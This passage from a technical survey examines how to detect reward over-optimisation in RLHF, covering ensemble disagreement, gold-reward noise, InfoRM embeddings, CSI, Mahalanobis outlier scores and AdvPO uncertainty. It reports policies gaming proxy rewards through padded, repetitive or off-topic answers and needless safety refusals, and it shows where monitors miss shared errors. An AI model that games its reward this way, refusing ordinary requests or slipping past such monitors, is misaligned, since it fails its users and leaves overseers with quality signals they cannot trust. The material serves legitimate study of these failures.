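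The bound also assumes that the candidates come from a fixed distribution, a limitation that matters more for reinforcement learning. It can cover searches that react to earlier scores, but only if, given everything seen so far, the errors still average zero and are sub-Gaussian with the same v. Policy training can break this condition by making overrated responses more common.

Suppose every ensemble member overrates padded answers by 2 points, and 1% of the SFT model's answers are padded. This bias adds 0.02 to the average error and 0.04 to its variance. If training raises the share of padded answers to 99%, the bias adds 1.98 to the average error but still only 0.04 to the variance. A researcher who re-estimated v from the new policy's responses would see no increase, because the formula counts an error common to almost all responses as part of the prompt's offset. To detect the change,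 she would have to compare the average error with its value for the SFT model.

### Noise in the gold reward

To estimate ρ or v, researchers need to measure each member's error against a gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is q + η, where η is noise with variance τ², independent of the members' errors. Member j's measured error is then e_j − η. Because the same η enters every member's measured error, it looks exactly like a shared error. It adds τ² to the measured error variance of the mean and does not change disagreement.

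Even modest noise can be misleading. For five members with independent errors and σ = 1, noise with a variance of 0.5 raises the measured error variance of the mean from 0.20 to 0.70. The members' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.33, and the effective number of members appears to be 2.1 instead of 5.

As a correction, Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the members' errors against two gold rewards with independent noise, then computing the covariance between the two sets of measurements. Each gold reward's noise appears in only one set, so it drops out of the covariance on average. In a simulation where the true error variance of the mean was 0.625, one gold reward with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

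The correction depends on the two gold rewards making unrelated errors. If both overrate padded answers as much as the ensemble does, that bias disappears from both sets of measured errors, and the ensemble members' errors look more independent than they are. Pairing an exact checker with a reward model is safer than using two reward models.

Afrin and Shihab also compared two reward models that might serve as gold rewards, one built on Llama 3 8B and the other on Mistral 7B. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school-level maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Open-ended responses that scored higher on one model therefore tended to score lower on the other, so at least one model was a poor measure of quality there.

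### Audits with real reward models

In one audit, Afrin and Shihab used four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. Two small language models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters, generated the candidate responses. The ensemble had an effective size of about 1.5 members when measured against a gold reward model built on Llama. Random noise in the gold model would make this estimate too low, and errors it shares with the ensemble would make it too high.

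Compared with a single DeBERTa reward model, the ensemble reduced the overstatement of the best of 32 responses from 1.19 to 0.80 for the smaller generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the larger one. The shortfall in gold reward from the best available candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45 respectively. This agrees with the normal example above, where shared error affected overstatement much more than the quality of the selected response. The ensemble also included reward models larger than the single one, so the number of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

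The audit on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, is more reliable because an exact checker supplied the gold reward. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on 32 candidate answers per problem. The generator had only 360 million parameters and answered correctly about 3% of the time, so 41% of the problems had any correct candidate.

With all five reward models, taking the mean score selected a correct answer on 12 of 120 test problems. Taking the minimum, penalising disagreement and weighting models by their error covariance each selected one on 13, and the best single reward model selected one on 9. These differences are too small to show that any rule beats the mean. Averaged over all combinations, five reward models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Because the generator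 was so weak, the audit provides little evidence about how the rules would compare when most candidates are plausible.

Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task. Their certificate estimates the error variance from pairs of answers to the same problem, adds a margin for sampling error, and calculates how badly selection could go wrong. It uses the known range of the scores instead of the sub-Gaussian assumption. With 80 pairs, the median variance estimate was 0.017, but the margin was about 0.61. As a result, all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and K they tested gave the largest possible bound, which provides no information.

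The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Developers could collect that many for maths problems with an automatic checker, but could hardly do so with human raters. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the sampled task and candidate distribution, which training would change.

They also tested disagreement as a way to choose training data. Policies trained on prompts with high disagreement scored slightly higher than policies trained on random prompts, by 0.023 on average. With only three training seeds, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive.

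### When disagreement and shared error rise together

The trade-off between disagreement and shared error applies when comparing ensembles with the same σ. A detector instead compares responses, and σ can vary between them. In an earlier example, the members' errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar responses and 2 on unfamiliar ones. If five such members have an error correlation of 0.6, the error variance of their mean rises from 0.17 on familiar responses to 2.72 on unfamiliar ones, and disagreement rises from 0.08 to 1.28. Both increase by a factor of 16, so disagreement would be a good warning even though it doesn't measure the shared error.

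The warning fails if the members' errors also become much more correlated. With a correlation of 0.98 on unfamiliar responses, the error variance of the mean is 3.94, but disagreement falls to 0.064. In this example, disagreement rises only if the correlation on unfamiliar responses stays below 0.975. A wide range of correlations meets that condition, but a small rise might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The earlier example of reward models that overrate length is favourable because shared error and spread grew in proportion, so a developer could have noticed the rising spread.

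Zerhoudi's survey experiment shows that disagreement can be useful despite a large shared error. For predictions of how many people in a country had chosen an answer, disagreement was higher on an invalid prediction than on a valid one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For predicted differences between two countries, the figure was 87%. Taking a difference removes errors that are the same in both countries, which made up 65% of the shared error variance. Similarly, comparing two responses to the same prompt removes errors that depend only on the prompt, but it does not remove a bias towards longer responses.

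Low disagreement was still a poor guarantee of validity. After Zerhoudi discarded the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining comparisons that could be clearly judged were invalid, down from 63.7%.

Task difficulty alone can also make disagreement and error rise together. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) studied a panel of AI models that forecast asset prices. Their mean error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 21.1 in the quarter with the most. But the error from predicting no change rose almost identically, from 9.9 to 21.2. Disagreement identified cases where prices were volatile, not cases where the models were unusually bad at forecasting. With reward models, comparing only responses to the same prompt guards against this confound.

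Research on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, gives reasons for caution about relying on ensemble disagreement for unfamiliar inputs. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that disagreement ranked errors well near the training data and less well further away, although it remained informative in two tests on held-out data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robotics model with five output heads on one shared network. Replacing it with five independently trained models roughly halved the ratio of error to spread, though the five also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total. If every member makes the same error because the type of model is inadequate for the task, disagreement can't reveal it, even when the members are trained fully independently.

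None of these studies optimised a policy against an ensemble. To test whether disagreement still rises with shared error during optimisation, researchers could use a task with an exact checker and estimate σ and ρ separately for responses from the SFT model and from increasingly optimised policies. Disagreement would be a useful warning if σ grew faster than the members' errors converged.

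## Computing outlier scores on reward-model embeddings

Reward models that have learned the same rule can agree on the score for a response unlike anything in their training data. In the earlier example of five models that overrated length, penalising disagreement hardly reduced the bonus for a summary that was far too long. But that summary was far longer than nearly everything in the training data, which a developer can measure without comparing scores.

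An outlier score measures how far a response's embedding is from those of ordinary responses, and it needs only one reward model. The reward model computes its reward from the embedding, so a policy can raise its proxy reward only by changing the embeddings of its responses. If these end up far from the ordinary ones, the reward model is extrapolating, even if other reward models would extrapolate in the same way.

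Distance measures only how unfamiliar a response is, so a policy that has learned to write better answers than the SFT model may also produce outliers. Distance can also fail to detect a policy that overuses a familiar kind of response. In the T5 dialogue experiments, the policy wrote far too many lists, but each list may look ordinary on its own.

### A reward model with an information bottleneck

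The embedding of a standard reward model can represent much besides quality, such as the topic and the wording of the prompt. A response can be unusual in these respects without being bad. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to remove such details by training the reward model with an information bottleneck. Their reward model has three parts:

- A language model reads the prompt and response.
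- A linear layer, the encoder head, turns the result into a mean aᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each coordinate of the embedding. Training then draws the coordinate at random as aᵢ + sᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard normal noise.
- A small neural network, the reward head, turns the embedding into a score.

The objective uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Miao and colleagues want the embedding to have high mutual information with the preference label, and low mutual information with whatever else is in the text. They can't compute these quantities directly, so they maximise a lower bound, averaged over comparisons:

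log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − β(KL⁺ + KL⁻).

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and the first term is the usual Bradley–Terry log-probability. KL⁺ and KL⁻ are the KL divergences of the two embeddings' distributions from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every input. For one response, the KL divergence is

½ Σ (aᵢ² + sᵢ² − 1 − log sᵢ²),

summed over the coordinates. A coordinate with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 costs nothing, because it is pure noise. Moving its mean to 2 costs 2 nats, which is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction of the label enough.

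The constant β sets the penalty for each nat of information the embedding keeps. If β is too small, the embedding keeps details unrelated to preference, and if it is too large, the embedding loses details that matter. Miao and colleagues tried β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and embeddings of 32, 64 and 128 coordinates. They got the best policies with β = 0.1 and 128 coordinates.

This bottleneck lets through very little information. An encoder that ignores its input incurs no penalty and gives every comparison a probability of 50%, for an average log-probability of −0.69. A perfect reward model would raise that to 0. At the optimum, the penalty can't exceed this gain of 0.69, so with β = 0.1 the embeddings of the two responses in a pair can carry at most 6.9 nats in total. If noisy labels keep the average log-probability at −0.55, the limit is 1.4 nats. With so little information spread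 across 128 coordinates, most of them must be close to noise.

The researchers expect responses that exploit the reward model to be outliers in this embedding. Once training has removed irrelevant details, ordinary responses should cluster tightly, and a response that departs from human preferences should fall outside the cluster. A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), also cites work in other fields that used bottleneck embeddings to detect anomalies.

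However, the bottleneck removes only information that doesn't help predict the labels, so it can't distinguish a real sign of quality from a spurious one that predicts them equally well. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, the embedding can still encode length. Padding an answer may then move its embedding in the same direction as adding useful detail.

### The Cluster Separation Index

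The 2024 paper measures how far a policy has moved with the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). The developer embeds a batch of policy outputs and a batch of SFT outputs with the InfoRM reward model, then takes three steps:

1. Group the policy outputs into clusters C₁ to Cₙ with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
2. Find the centre of each cluster (the average of its points) and the Euclidean distance dᵢ from that centre to the nearest SFT output.
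3. Multiply each distance by the number of outputs in the cluster, and add up the results.

The formula is

CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ.

Suppose 90 of 100 policy outputs form a cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest SFT output, and the other 10 form a cluster whose centre is 6 from the nearest SFT output. CSI is then 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 6 = 78. If training moves another 30 outputs into the distant cluster, CSI rises to 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 6 = 252.

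CSI grows with the number of policy outputs. With 200 outputs and the original 90–10 split, it would be 156, even though the policy hasn't changed. Dividing CSI by the number of outputs gives an average distance, which doesn't grow in this way. The average is 0.78 before the shift and 2.52 after it. CSI also depends on the number of SFT outputs, because a larger set is more likely to include one close to any given centre. A developer should therefore use the same SFT outputs throughout a run. CSI values from different reward models are not comparable, since each embedding has its own scale.

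DBSCAN gives the same noise label to every point that belongs to no dense group, and the published pseudocode treats all the points with that label as one cluster. This can understate how far isolated outputs are from the SFT outputs. If the 10 distant outputs in the example were scattered on all sides of the SFT outputs, their average could lie in the middle, perhaps 0.2 from an SFT output, and CSI would be 20 instead of 78. Treating each isolated output as its own cluster avoids this problem.

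The pseudocode also runs DBSCAN with its default settings. In scikit-learn, the usual Python library, these treat two points as neighbours if they are within 0.5 of each other. But if the 128 coordinates are independent and each has a variance of 1, two random outputs are typically about 16 apart, so DBSCAN would label nearly everything as noise. CSI would then depend only on the average of the whole batch. How likely this is depends on the scale of the embedding, so the developer should check how many outputs DBSCAN labels as noise before relying on CSI.

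### Mahalanobis distance and the share of outliers

Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, although ordinary responses may vary a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another. The 2025 paper therefore uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction. Let m be the mean of the SFT outputs' embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix. The squared distance of a policy output with embedding φ is

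D² = (φ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − m).

For example, suppose the embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9/4 = 2.25 and 9/0.25 = 36, respectively. Ordinary responses often reach 3 on the first coordinate, whereas a value of 3 on the second is six standard deviations from the mean.

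If the SFT embeddings follow a normal distribution, D² for ordinary outputs follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per embedding coordinate. This distribution gives a p-value, the probability that an ordinary output would be at least as far from the mean. With two coordinates the p-value is e^(−D²/2), which is 0.32 for (3, 0) and about 0.00000002 for (0, 3).

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of policy outputs with a p-value below a chosen level, such as 0.01. At that level, the test flags 1% of ordinary outputs if the normal assumption holds, so a developer who checks 500 outputs from a healthy policy should expect about five outliers. Because MOP is a share, it doesn't grow with the size of the batch. It also ignores how extreme an outlier is, so an output at (0, 30) counts no more than one at (0, 3). MOP may barely change even if all of a policy's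 outputs move most of the way to the threshold.

The assumption that embeddings are normally distributed can fail badly if ordinary responses fall into separate groups. Suppose half of the SFT outputs are refusals with embeddings near −5 on some coordinate, and the other half are answers near 5. Their mean is 0, so a policy output at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero on that coordinate, although no SFT output is near it. CSI can handle this case better because it uses the distance to the nearest SFT output.

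Miao and colleagues bring the distribution closer to normal by dropping samples outside a high-probability region. They also apply a mapping that preserves local differences between embeddings, to make hacked responses easier to separate. Both steps can change the false-alarm rate. For instance, dropping the most extreme SFT outputs leaves a set that is less spread out than ordinary responses are, so the test flags more than 1% of ordinary responses.

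### Dimensions, sample size and prompts

The number of coordinates strongly affects how well the test detects a shift. Suppose a policy's outputs move by six standard deviations in one direction and otherwise vary just as the SFT outputs do. If the developer knows the true mean and covariance, the results are:

| Coordinates in the embedding | Squared distance needed for p < 0.01 | Share of shifted outputs flagged |
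|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | Over 99% |
| 128 | 168 | About 40% |
| 4,096 | About 4,310 | About 3% |

The shift adds 36 to the average squared distance in every row. In an embedding with 4,096 coordinates, like LLaMA 7B's, ordinary variation in the other coordinates almost hides the shift. This is a good reason to prefer a compact embedding, separate from the claim that the bottleneck removes irrelevant details.

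InfoRM's 128 coordinates may still be more than necessary if most of them are close to noise. When the developer uses randomly drawn embeddings, the unused coordinates dilute the signal, as in the table. She can avoid the random noise by using only the means aᵢ, but on an unused coordinate the means hardly vary between SFT outputs. Mahalanobis distance divides by that tiny variance, so a trivial change in the mean can make an output look like an extreme outlier. Dropping the coordinates whose means have almost no variance would reduce both problems.

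In practice, the developer also has to estimate the mean and covariance, and a covariance matrix for 128 coordinates has 8,256 distinct entries. With 1,000 SFT outputs, estimation error would make the test flag about 14% of new SFT outputs instead of 1%. With 10,000, it would flag about 1.4%. A developer who didn't know this might mistake a MOP of 14% before training for serious over-optimisation.

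The developer can instead hold back some SFT outputs when fitting the mean and covariance, compute their distances, and set the threshold at the distance that only 1% of them exceed. This corrects for estimation error and doesn't assume that the embeddings are normally distributed, but it can't make Mahalanobis distance useful for data in separate groups.

She should also use the same prompts for the SFT outputs and the policy outputs. The embedding depends on the prompt as well as the response, so unusual prompts can produce outliers whatever the policy writes. Comparing each policy output with several SFT responses to the same prompt is even stricter, and necessary if the distance will be used to help rank responses to the same prompt.

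### How much of the distance is just proxy reward

Distance and proxy reward are not separate measurements. Suppose the reward head is linear, so the score is wᵀφ for a vector of weights w, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which a response's score differs from the SFT average. If the developer rescales the embedding so that SFT outputs have the same spread in every direction, the squared distance splits, by Pythagoras's theorem, into

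D² = z² + R².

The first part comes from movement in the one direction that changes the score. The second comes from movement at right angles to it.

In the two-coordinate example, let the weights be 1 and 2. The SFT scores then have a variance of 1² × 4 + 2² × 0.25 = 5. The point (0, 3) has a score of 6, so z² = 36/5 = 7.2, and the remaining 28.8 of its squared distance comes from movement that leaves the score unchanged. The point (3, 0) has a score of 3, so z² = 1.8 and the remainder is 0.45.

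The distance is therefore always at least |z|. If training raises a response's proxy reward by four standard deviations, its Mahalanobis distance must be at least 4, even if the whole gain is genuine. With two coordinates, the test flags a response at that distance. A rise in MOP during training may then add no information beyond the proxy reward.

A developer can remove this overlap by testing R² alone, with one fewer degree of freedom. R² measures how unusual a response is apart from its proxy reward, so it can distinguish two responses with equal proxy rewards. The split is only approximate for InfoRM, because its reward head is a small neural network. It also applies only if the distance and the proxy reward come from the same reward model. If a developer uses an InfoRM model only as a monitor while the policy trains against another reward model, the distance is less closely tied to the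 proxy reward. But the policy might then exploit an error that doesn't change the monitor's embeddings.

### Why disagreement among linear heads is a distance

Distance also has a close connection with disagreement. Suppose an ensemble has many linear heads on one fixed embedding φ. Head j gives the score wⱼᵀφ, which differs from the average score by (wⱼ − w̄)ᵀφ, where w̄ is the average weight vector. Squaring these differences and averaging them over the heads gives the variance of the scores,

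φᵀCφ,

where C is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. This has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin, with C in place of the inverse covariance.

Bayesian linear regression shows what C should be. Suppose that before training each weight is normally distributed with variance 1/λ, and that the training scores contain independent noise with variance 1. After the head has trained on embeddings φ₁ to φ_N, the remaining uncertainty about the weights has covariance M⁻¹, where

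M = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. Heads drawn at random from this distribution give scores with variance φᵀM⁻¹φ.

If the embedding has a single coordinate, M is λ plus the sum of the squared training values. Larger training values determine that coordinate's weight more precisely, so the heads agree more about it. In a larger embedding, the heads likewise agree more along directions in which the training embeddings varied more. The training labels don't appear in M, so under these assumptions disagreement among the heads depends only on where the training embeddings lie.

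When the training embeddings have a mean of zero, the variance of the heads' scores multiplied by the number of embeddings nearly matches the squared Mahalanobis distance. For 1,000 embeddings with the variances used above and λ = 1, M has diagonal entries of 4,001 and 251. The variance of the heads' scores is 9/4,001 ≈ 0.00225 at (3, 0) and 9/251 ≈ 0.0359 at (0, 3). Multiplying by 1,000 gives 2.25 and 35.9, compared with squared distances of 2.25 and 36.

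This equivalence requires heads that vary independently. Five linear heads trained to convergence on the same data with the same positive regularisation all reach the same solution, even from different starting weights, because there is only one best fit. They therefore agree on every response, including outliers. Training each head on different data or stopping early leaves some variation, but the variance across only five heads is a noisy estimate. Computing φᵀM⁻¹φ directly gives the value that this variance would approach as the number of independently varied heads grew.

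The match also fails if the embeddings are not centred on zero. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. An all-zero embedding is ten standard deviations from the mean in that coordinate, so a Mahalanobis distance from the mean would flag it. But every linear head without an added constant gives it a score of exactly 0, so the heads do not disagree.

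### AdvPO's uncertainty score

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* uses this distance as its measure of uncertainty:

U = b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ).

The matrix M includes the embeddings of both responses in every training comparison. The paper assumes that pretraining gives the reward model an embedding that works for many kinds of text, while the head's weights depend entirely on the preference data. It cites experiments in which retraining only the last layer of a network, on a small dataset without a misleading correlation, made the network much more robust to that correlation. If the embedding is good, most of the risk comes from applying the head's weights to responses unlike those in the training data.

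The proof has two main steps. It first shows that, with a chosen probability, the true weights w* lie in a region around the estimated weights ŵ, defined by

(w* − ŵ)ᵀM(w* − ŵ) ≤ b².

This region is narrow in directions where the training data is plentiful and wide elsewhere. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the effect of any error in the weights on a response's score:

|(w* − ŵ)ᵀφ| ≤ b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ).

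The full bound on the reward model's error is U plus a constant that covers the part the linear approximation leaves out. The paper drops the constant because it is the same for every response and so doesn't affect comparisons between them.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and a technical condition on how it learns, so it is not a guarantee for any real reward model. The paper defends these assumptions by citing a study of language models that made similar ones and got useful results. It also doesn't calculate b for its data, and for training it chooses b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 according to how well the policy does, so U is not a calibrated error bar. This matters little for detection, since multiplying every score by the same b doesn't change their order.

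A more serious limitation is that U measures only uncertainty about the weights. If the embedding barely represents factual accuracy, accurate and inaccurate responses may have nearly the same embedding. U will then be nearly the same for both, and may be low.

M may also overstate how much the reward model has learned. It counts each embedding separately, although the Bradley–Terry fit uses only the differences within a pair. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from differences between prompts and 1 from differences between responses to the same prompt. The difference between two independent responses would have a variance of 8, but the difference between two responses to the same prompt has a variance of only 2. Counting embeddings separately therefore makes the data look four times as informative about that coordinate as it is.

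Miao and colleagues use a related derivation to justify Mahalanobis distance as a training penalty. They build their matrix from differences between paired responses, which is closer to what the Bradley–Terry fit uses. But they treat the two responses in a pair as independent, which again ignores their shared prompt. To compare responses to one prompt, a developer could keep the differences in the matrix and measure each policy output relative to an SFT response to the same prompt. A full Bradley–Terry version would also weight each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the preference, because comparisons with a nearly certain outcome provide less information about the fitted weights.

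*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization* also tries a Gaussian process, a method that estimates a response's uncertainty from its similarity to individual training examples. With a linear measure of similarity, this becomes Bayesian linear regression again. More commonly, the measure fades with distance, so the method can assign high uncertainty to a response that falls in an empty region between two groups of training examples. However, the uncertainty levels off once a response is far from every example. The researchers built their Gaussian process from 2,000 randomly chosen training examples.

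With one reward model already in place, the linear version takes little extra computation. Building M takes one pass over the preference data. Once M is inverted, each new response takes about d² multiplications for an embedding with d coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates, that is about 17 million, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs to process a single token. Adding independently varied heads to the same embedding would mostly give a noisier version of the same distance. Extra reward models are more likely to provide new information if their embeddings differ, which requires changing more of the network than its last layer.

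## What tests show about embedding outliers and over-optimisation

An outlier score can detect over-optimisation only if the bad responses a policy learns lie further from the SFT outputs than its good ones. Miao and colleagues found this pattern with CSI in 2024 and with Mahalanobis distance in 2025. However, the failures they examined were obvious, and neither paper compares the scores with a gold reward. AdvPO and a 2026 paper on best-of-n sampling come closer to that comparison.

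### The jump in CSI

In 2024, Miao and colleagues used PPO to train two copies of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, one against a standard reward model and the other against an InfoRM reward model. They trained both reward models on the same human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. During both PPO runs, they embedded the policy's responses with InfoRM and computed CSI, so InfoRM acted only as a monitor in the run against the standard reward model. In that run, CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, while in the run against InfoRM it remained much lower.

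The researchers repeated the measurement with prompts from sixteen datasets and saw abrupt changes in CSI with all of them, which shows that the jump doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. But all sixteen sets of responses seem to come from the same two training runs, so the test doesn't show how often the jump would appear in other runs.

Miao and colleagues point out that CSI jumped when outliers appeared in the embedding, but this is almost guaranteed because CSI measures those outliers. It matters more whether CSI jumped when quality fell. They don't plot quality alongside CSI, so the jump could have come before quality peaked or well after. They call the detection timely, but they also list "some latency" among its limitations.

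The clustering step may also make a gradual change look sudden. CSI can understate the distance of scattered outputs until they form one cluster. A jump in CSI may therefore show when bad responses become similar to one another, some time after they first appear.

The same paper reports simulated runs that could have settled the timing. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of up to the same size, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Gold reward eventually fell under the standard reward model and kept rising under InfoRM, so a detector should flag the first run but not the second. The researchers plotted proxy and gold reward for these runs, but not CSI. The 2025 paper doesn't fill this gap, because its experiments had no gold reward.

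### What GPT-4 counted as reward hacking

To check whether the outliers were bad responses, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the trained policy's responses. Their prompt defines a response as hacked if it

- severely repeats itself,
- refuses an ordinary request out of excessive concern about safety, or
- strays far from the question.

In both papers, the responses that GPT-4 flagged mostly lay outside the region occupied by the SFT outputs, while the others lay within it.

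This test detects conspicuous failures rather than the proxy–gold gap. GPT-4 was given only the prompt and the response, so a flagged response may not have had a high proxy reward. A fluent answer full of invented facts has none of the three faults and would count as normal. In the example from Coste and colleagues, GPT-4 would probably have flagged the repetitive answer about Seattle's airport and passed the fluent one, even though the fluent one was less accurate.

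The researchers labelled only the trained policy's responses. SFT models also sometimes refuse and repeat themselves, so labelling their responses too would have been a useful control. If bad SFT responses lie among the good ones in the embedding space, the embedding may be detecting the trained policy's style of refusing rather than the fault itself.

Miao and colleagues cite their own earlier work as evidence that such GPT-4 labels agree closely with human judgement. That supports GPT-4's use of the three criteria, but it doesn't make the criteria more complete. The papers also plot the separation but don't report what share of outliers GPT-4 flagged or what share of flagged responses were outliers. A developer would need both figures to know how many false alarms and misses to expect.

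She could also find repetition and unnecessary refusals with much simpler tools, such as a count of repeated phrases. An outlier score is appealing mainly because it might reveal failures nobody thought to list, and labels based on a list of known failures can't be used to test whether it does.

### Four models and the MOP curves

The 2025 experiments used policies built on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with prompts from fifteen datasets. Miao and colleagues report that, for every model and dataset, flagged responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than SFT outputs or unflagged responses. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 result because it covers four base models. But all four policies went through the same pipeline, with the same preference data and an equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They note that harmlessness prompts are more prone to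 reward hacking, so unnecessary refusals may have been unusually common.

Under standard reward models, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The researchers plotted it for all fifteen datasets on Llama 2 7B and for three datasets on the other models. They also had GPT-4 compare responses from successive stages of training with the SFT model's. The policies' win rates fell late in training, and these results are the closest either paper comes to a gold-reward curve. Because a win rate reflects overall quality, MOP's agreement with it is more encouraging than its agreement with the three-fault labels. However, the paper doesn't report whether MOP rose before the win rate fell, and the same version of GPT-4 produced both the labels and the comparisons.

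The results for InfoRM are harder to interpret. On harmlessness prompts, policies trained against InfoRM also lost some of their win rate late in training, yet the paper describes their MOP as consistently low. If so, MOP missed a mild decline of the kind an early warning needs to catch. It may have registered the decline, though, since it was elevated in a separate tuning experiment on harmlessness prompts when the distance penalty was too weak.

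It is also unclear whether MOP provides any information that response length doesn't. On Llama 2 7B, policies trained against the standard reward model wrote substantially longer responses than those trained against InfoRM, so length alone would have distinguished the two kinds of run. The paper doesn't test whether MOP predicts quality among runs with similar length and KL divergence.

Miao and colleagues compared three distance measures on Llama 2 7B with one set of prompts. Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the flagged responses from the others. Euclidean distance left them overlapping heavily, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between embeddings, was close to zero for nearly all responses. The flagged responses had evidently moved only a short distance, but in directions where SFT outputs hardly vary. This weakens the case for CSI, which uses Euclidean distance,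 but doesn't refute it, because distance from the nearest SFT output can separate responses that distance from the mean does not.

No independent group appears to have published a test of CSI or MOP against gold reward. The two papers share a lead author and much of their experimental design, so the 2025 results extend the earlier ones but do not independently replicate them.

### Whether an existing reward model will do

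Both papers also examine the embedding space of a standard reward model. Responses were more scattered in that space, and the outliers did not reliably match the responses that GPT-4 had flagged. Miao and colleagues conclude that the outlier pattern is unique to InfoRM and that MOP applies only to InfoRM.

If they are right, a developer has to train an InfoRM model on her preference data and run a sample of responses through it while the policy trains, rather than just compute distances in the reward model she already has. She doesn't have to optimise the policy against the InfoRM model, since it worked as a separate monitor in the runs with standard reward models.

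The evidence that the pattern is unique is weak because it consists of visual comparisons. For their other plots of this kind, the researchers used t-SNE, a method that compresses embeddings into two dimensions. It keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so it is poorly suited to ruling out outliers. The 2025 paper doesn't report Mahalanobis distances in the standard reward model's embedding. Even these distances might have missed a real shift, since ordinary variation across thousands of coordinates can hide movement in a few of them. Two other lines of research did find a useful signal in ordinary reward models.

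### AdvPO's comparison with gold reward

The AdvPO study compared an embedding-based uncertainty score, U, with gold reward in the same plots that tested its ensembles. It computed U from the reward model used in training, which had no bottleneck. On dialogue data, U followed the proxy–gold gap more closely than the 3-billion-parameter ensemble's variance did.

Part of U's advantage may come from its built-in connection with proxy reward, since the gap also tends to grow as proxy reward grows. The ensemble had no such connection because it didn't include the proxy. Comparing U with the gap only among responses with nearly equal proxy rewards would show how much of their relationship doesn't depend on proxy reward.

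The plots also follow averages over a run, so they don't show whether U can identify the worst of several responses to the same prompt.

### Penalising distance during training

Miao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from policies they trained with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance. Comparing two policies trained against the same InfoRM reward model, one with the penalty and one without, isolates the penalty's effect. GPT-4 judged their responses to two sets of harmlessness prompts and two of helpfulness prompts. Across the four models, the penalised policy's wins exceeded its losses by 15 to 26 percentage points on harmlessness prompts and by 1 to 13 points on helpfulness prompts.

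Any penalty that restrains a policy might have produced some of this gain, so the researchers also compared the distance penalty with a tuned KL penalty. The margin in favour of the distance penalty was only 4 to 12 points on harmlessness prompts, but 34 to 46 points on the main helpfulness dataset. The KL penalty therefore provided much of the protection against bad refusals, but the distance penalty seems to have left the policy freer to improve its helpful answers. A comparison at equal KL divergence would be more convincing, and GPT-4's verdicts are only an approximate measure of quality.

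The penalised policies also had low MOP. This adds little, because their training penalised the same distance that MOP uses to identify outliers.

### Best-of-n with an exact checker

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested an outlier score on tasks where a program can check the answers. They adapted a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for exploring situations it can't yet predict. Their method reverses this by penalising responses whose internal representation is hard to predict. It works as follows:

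1. Take the vector that a frozen reward model produces at one of its internal layers for a prompt and response.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce this vector for ordinary responses sampled from the policy.
3. For each new response, use the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors as the uncertainty score.
4. Put rewards and uncertainty scores on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward, and select the response with the highest result.

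The predictor needs prompts and sampled responses but no preference labels. Its errors can resemble a distance that ignores the directions in which ordinary responses vary most. Suppose the vector has two coordinates, both averaging zero, and the predictor has learned to reproduce only the first, which varies more. A response at (3, 0) then has an error of 0, while one at (0, 3) has an error of 9. A predictor that reproduced both coordinates perfectly would have no error on either response, so it could not detect outliers.

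In experiments, predictors with a fuller architecture had about half the reconstruction error of simpler ones, but selection with them ended at 78% to 80% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 81% to 82% for the simpler ones. Developers therefore can't choose a predictor by reconstruction error alone.

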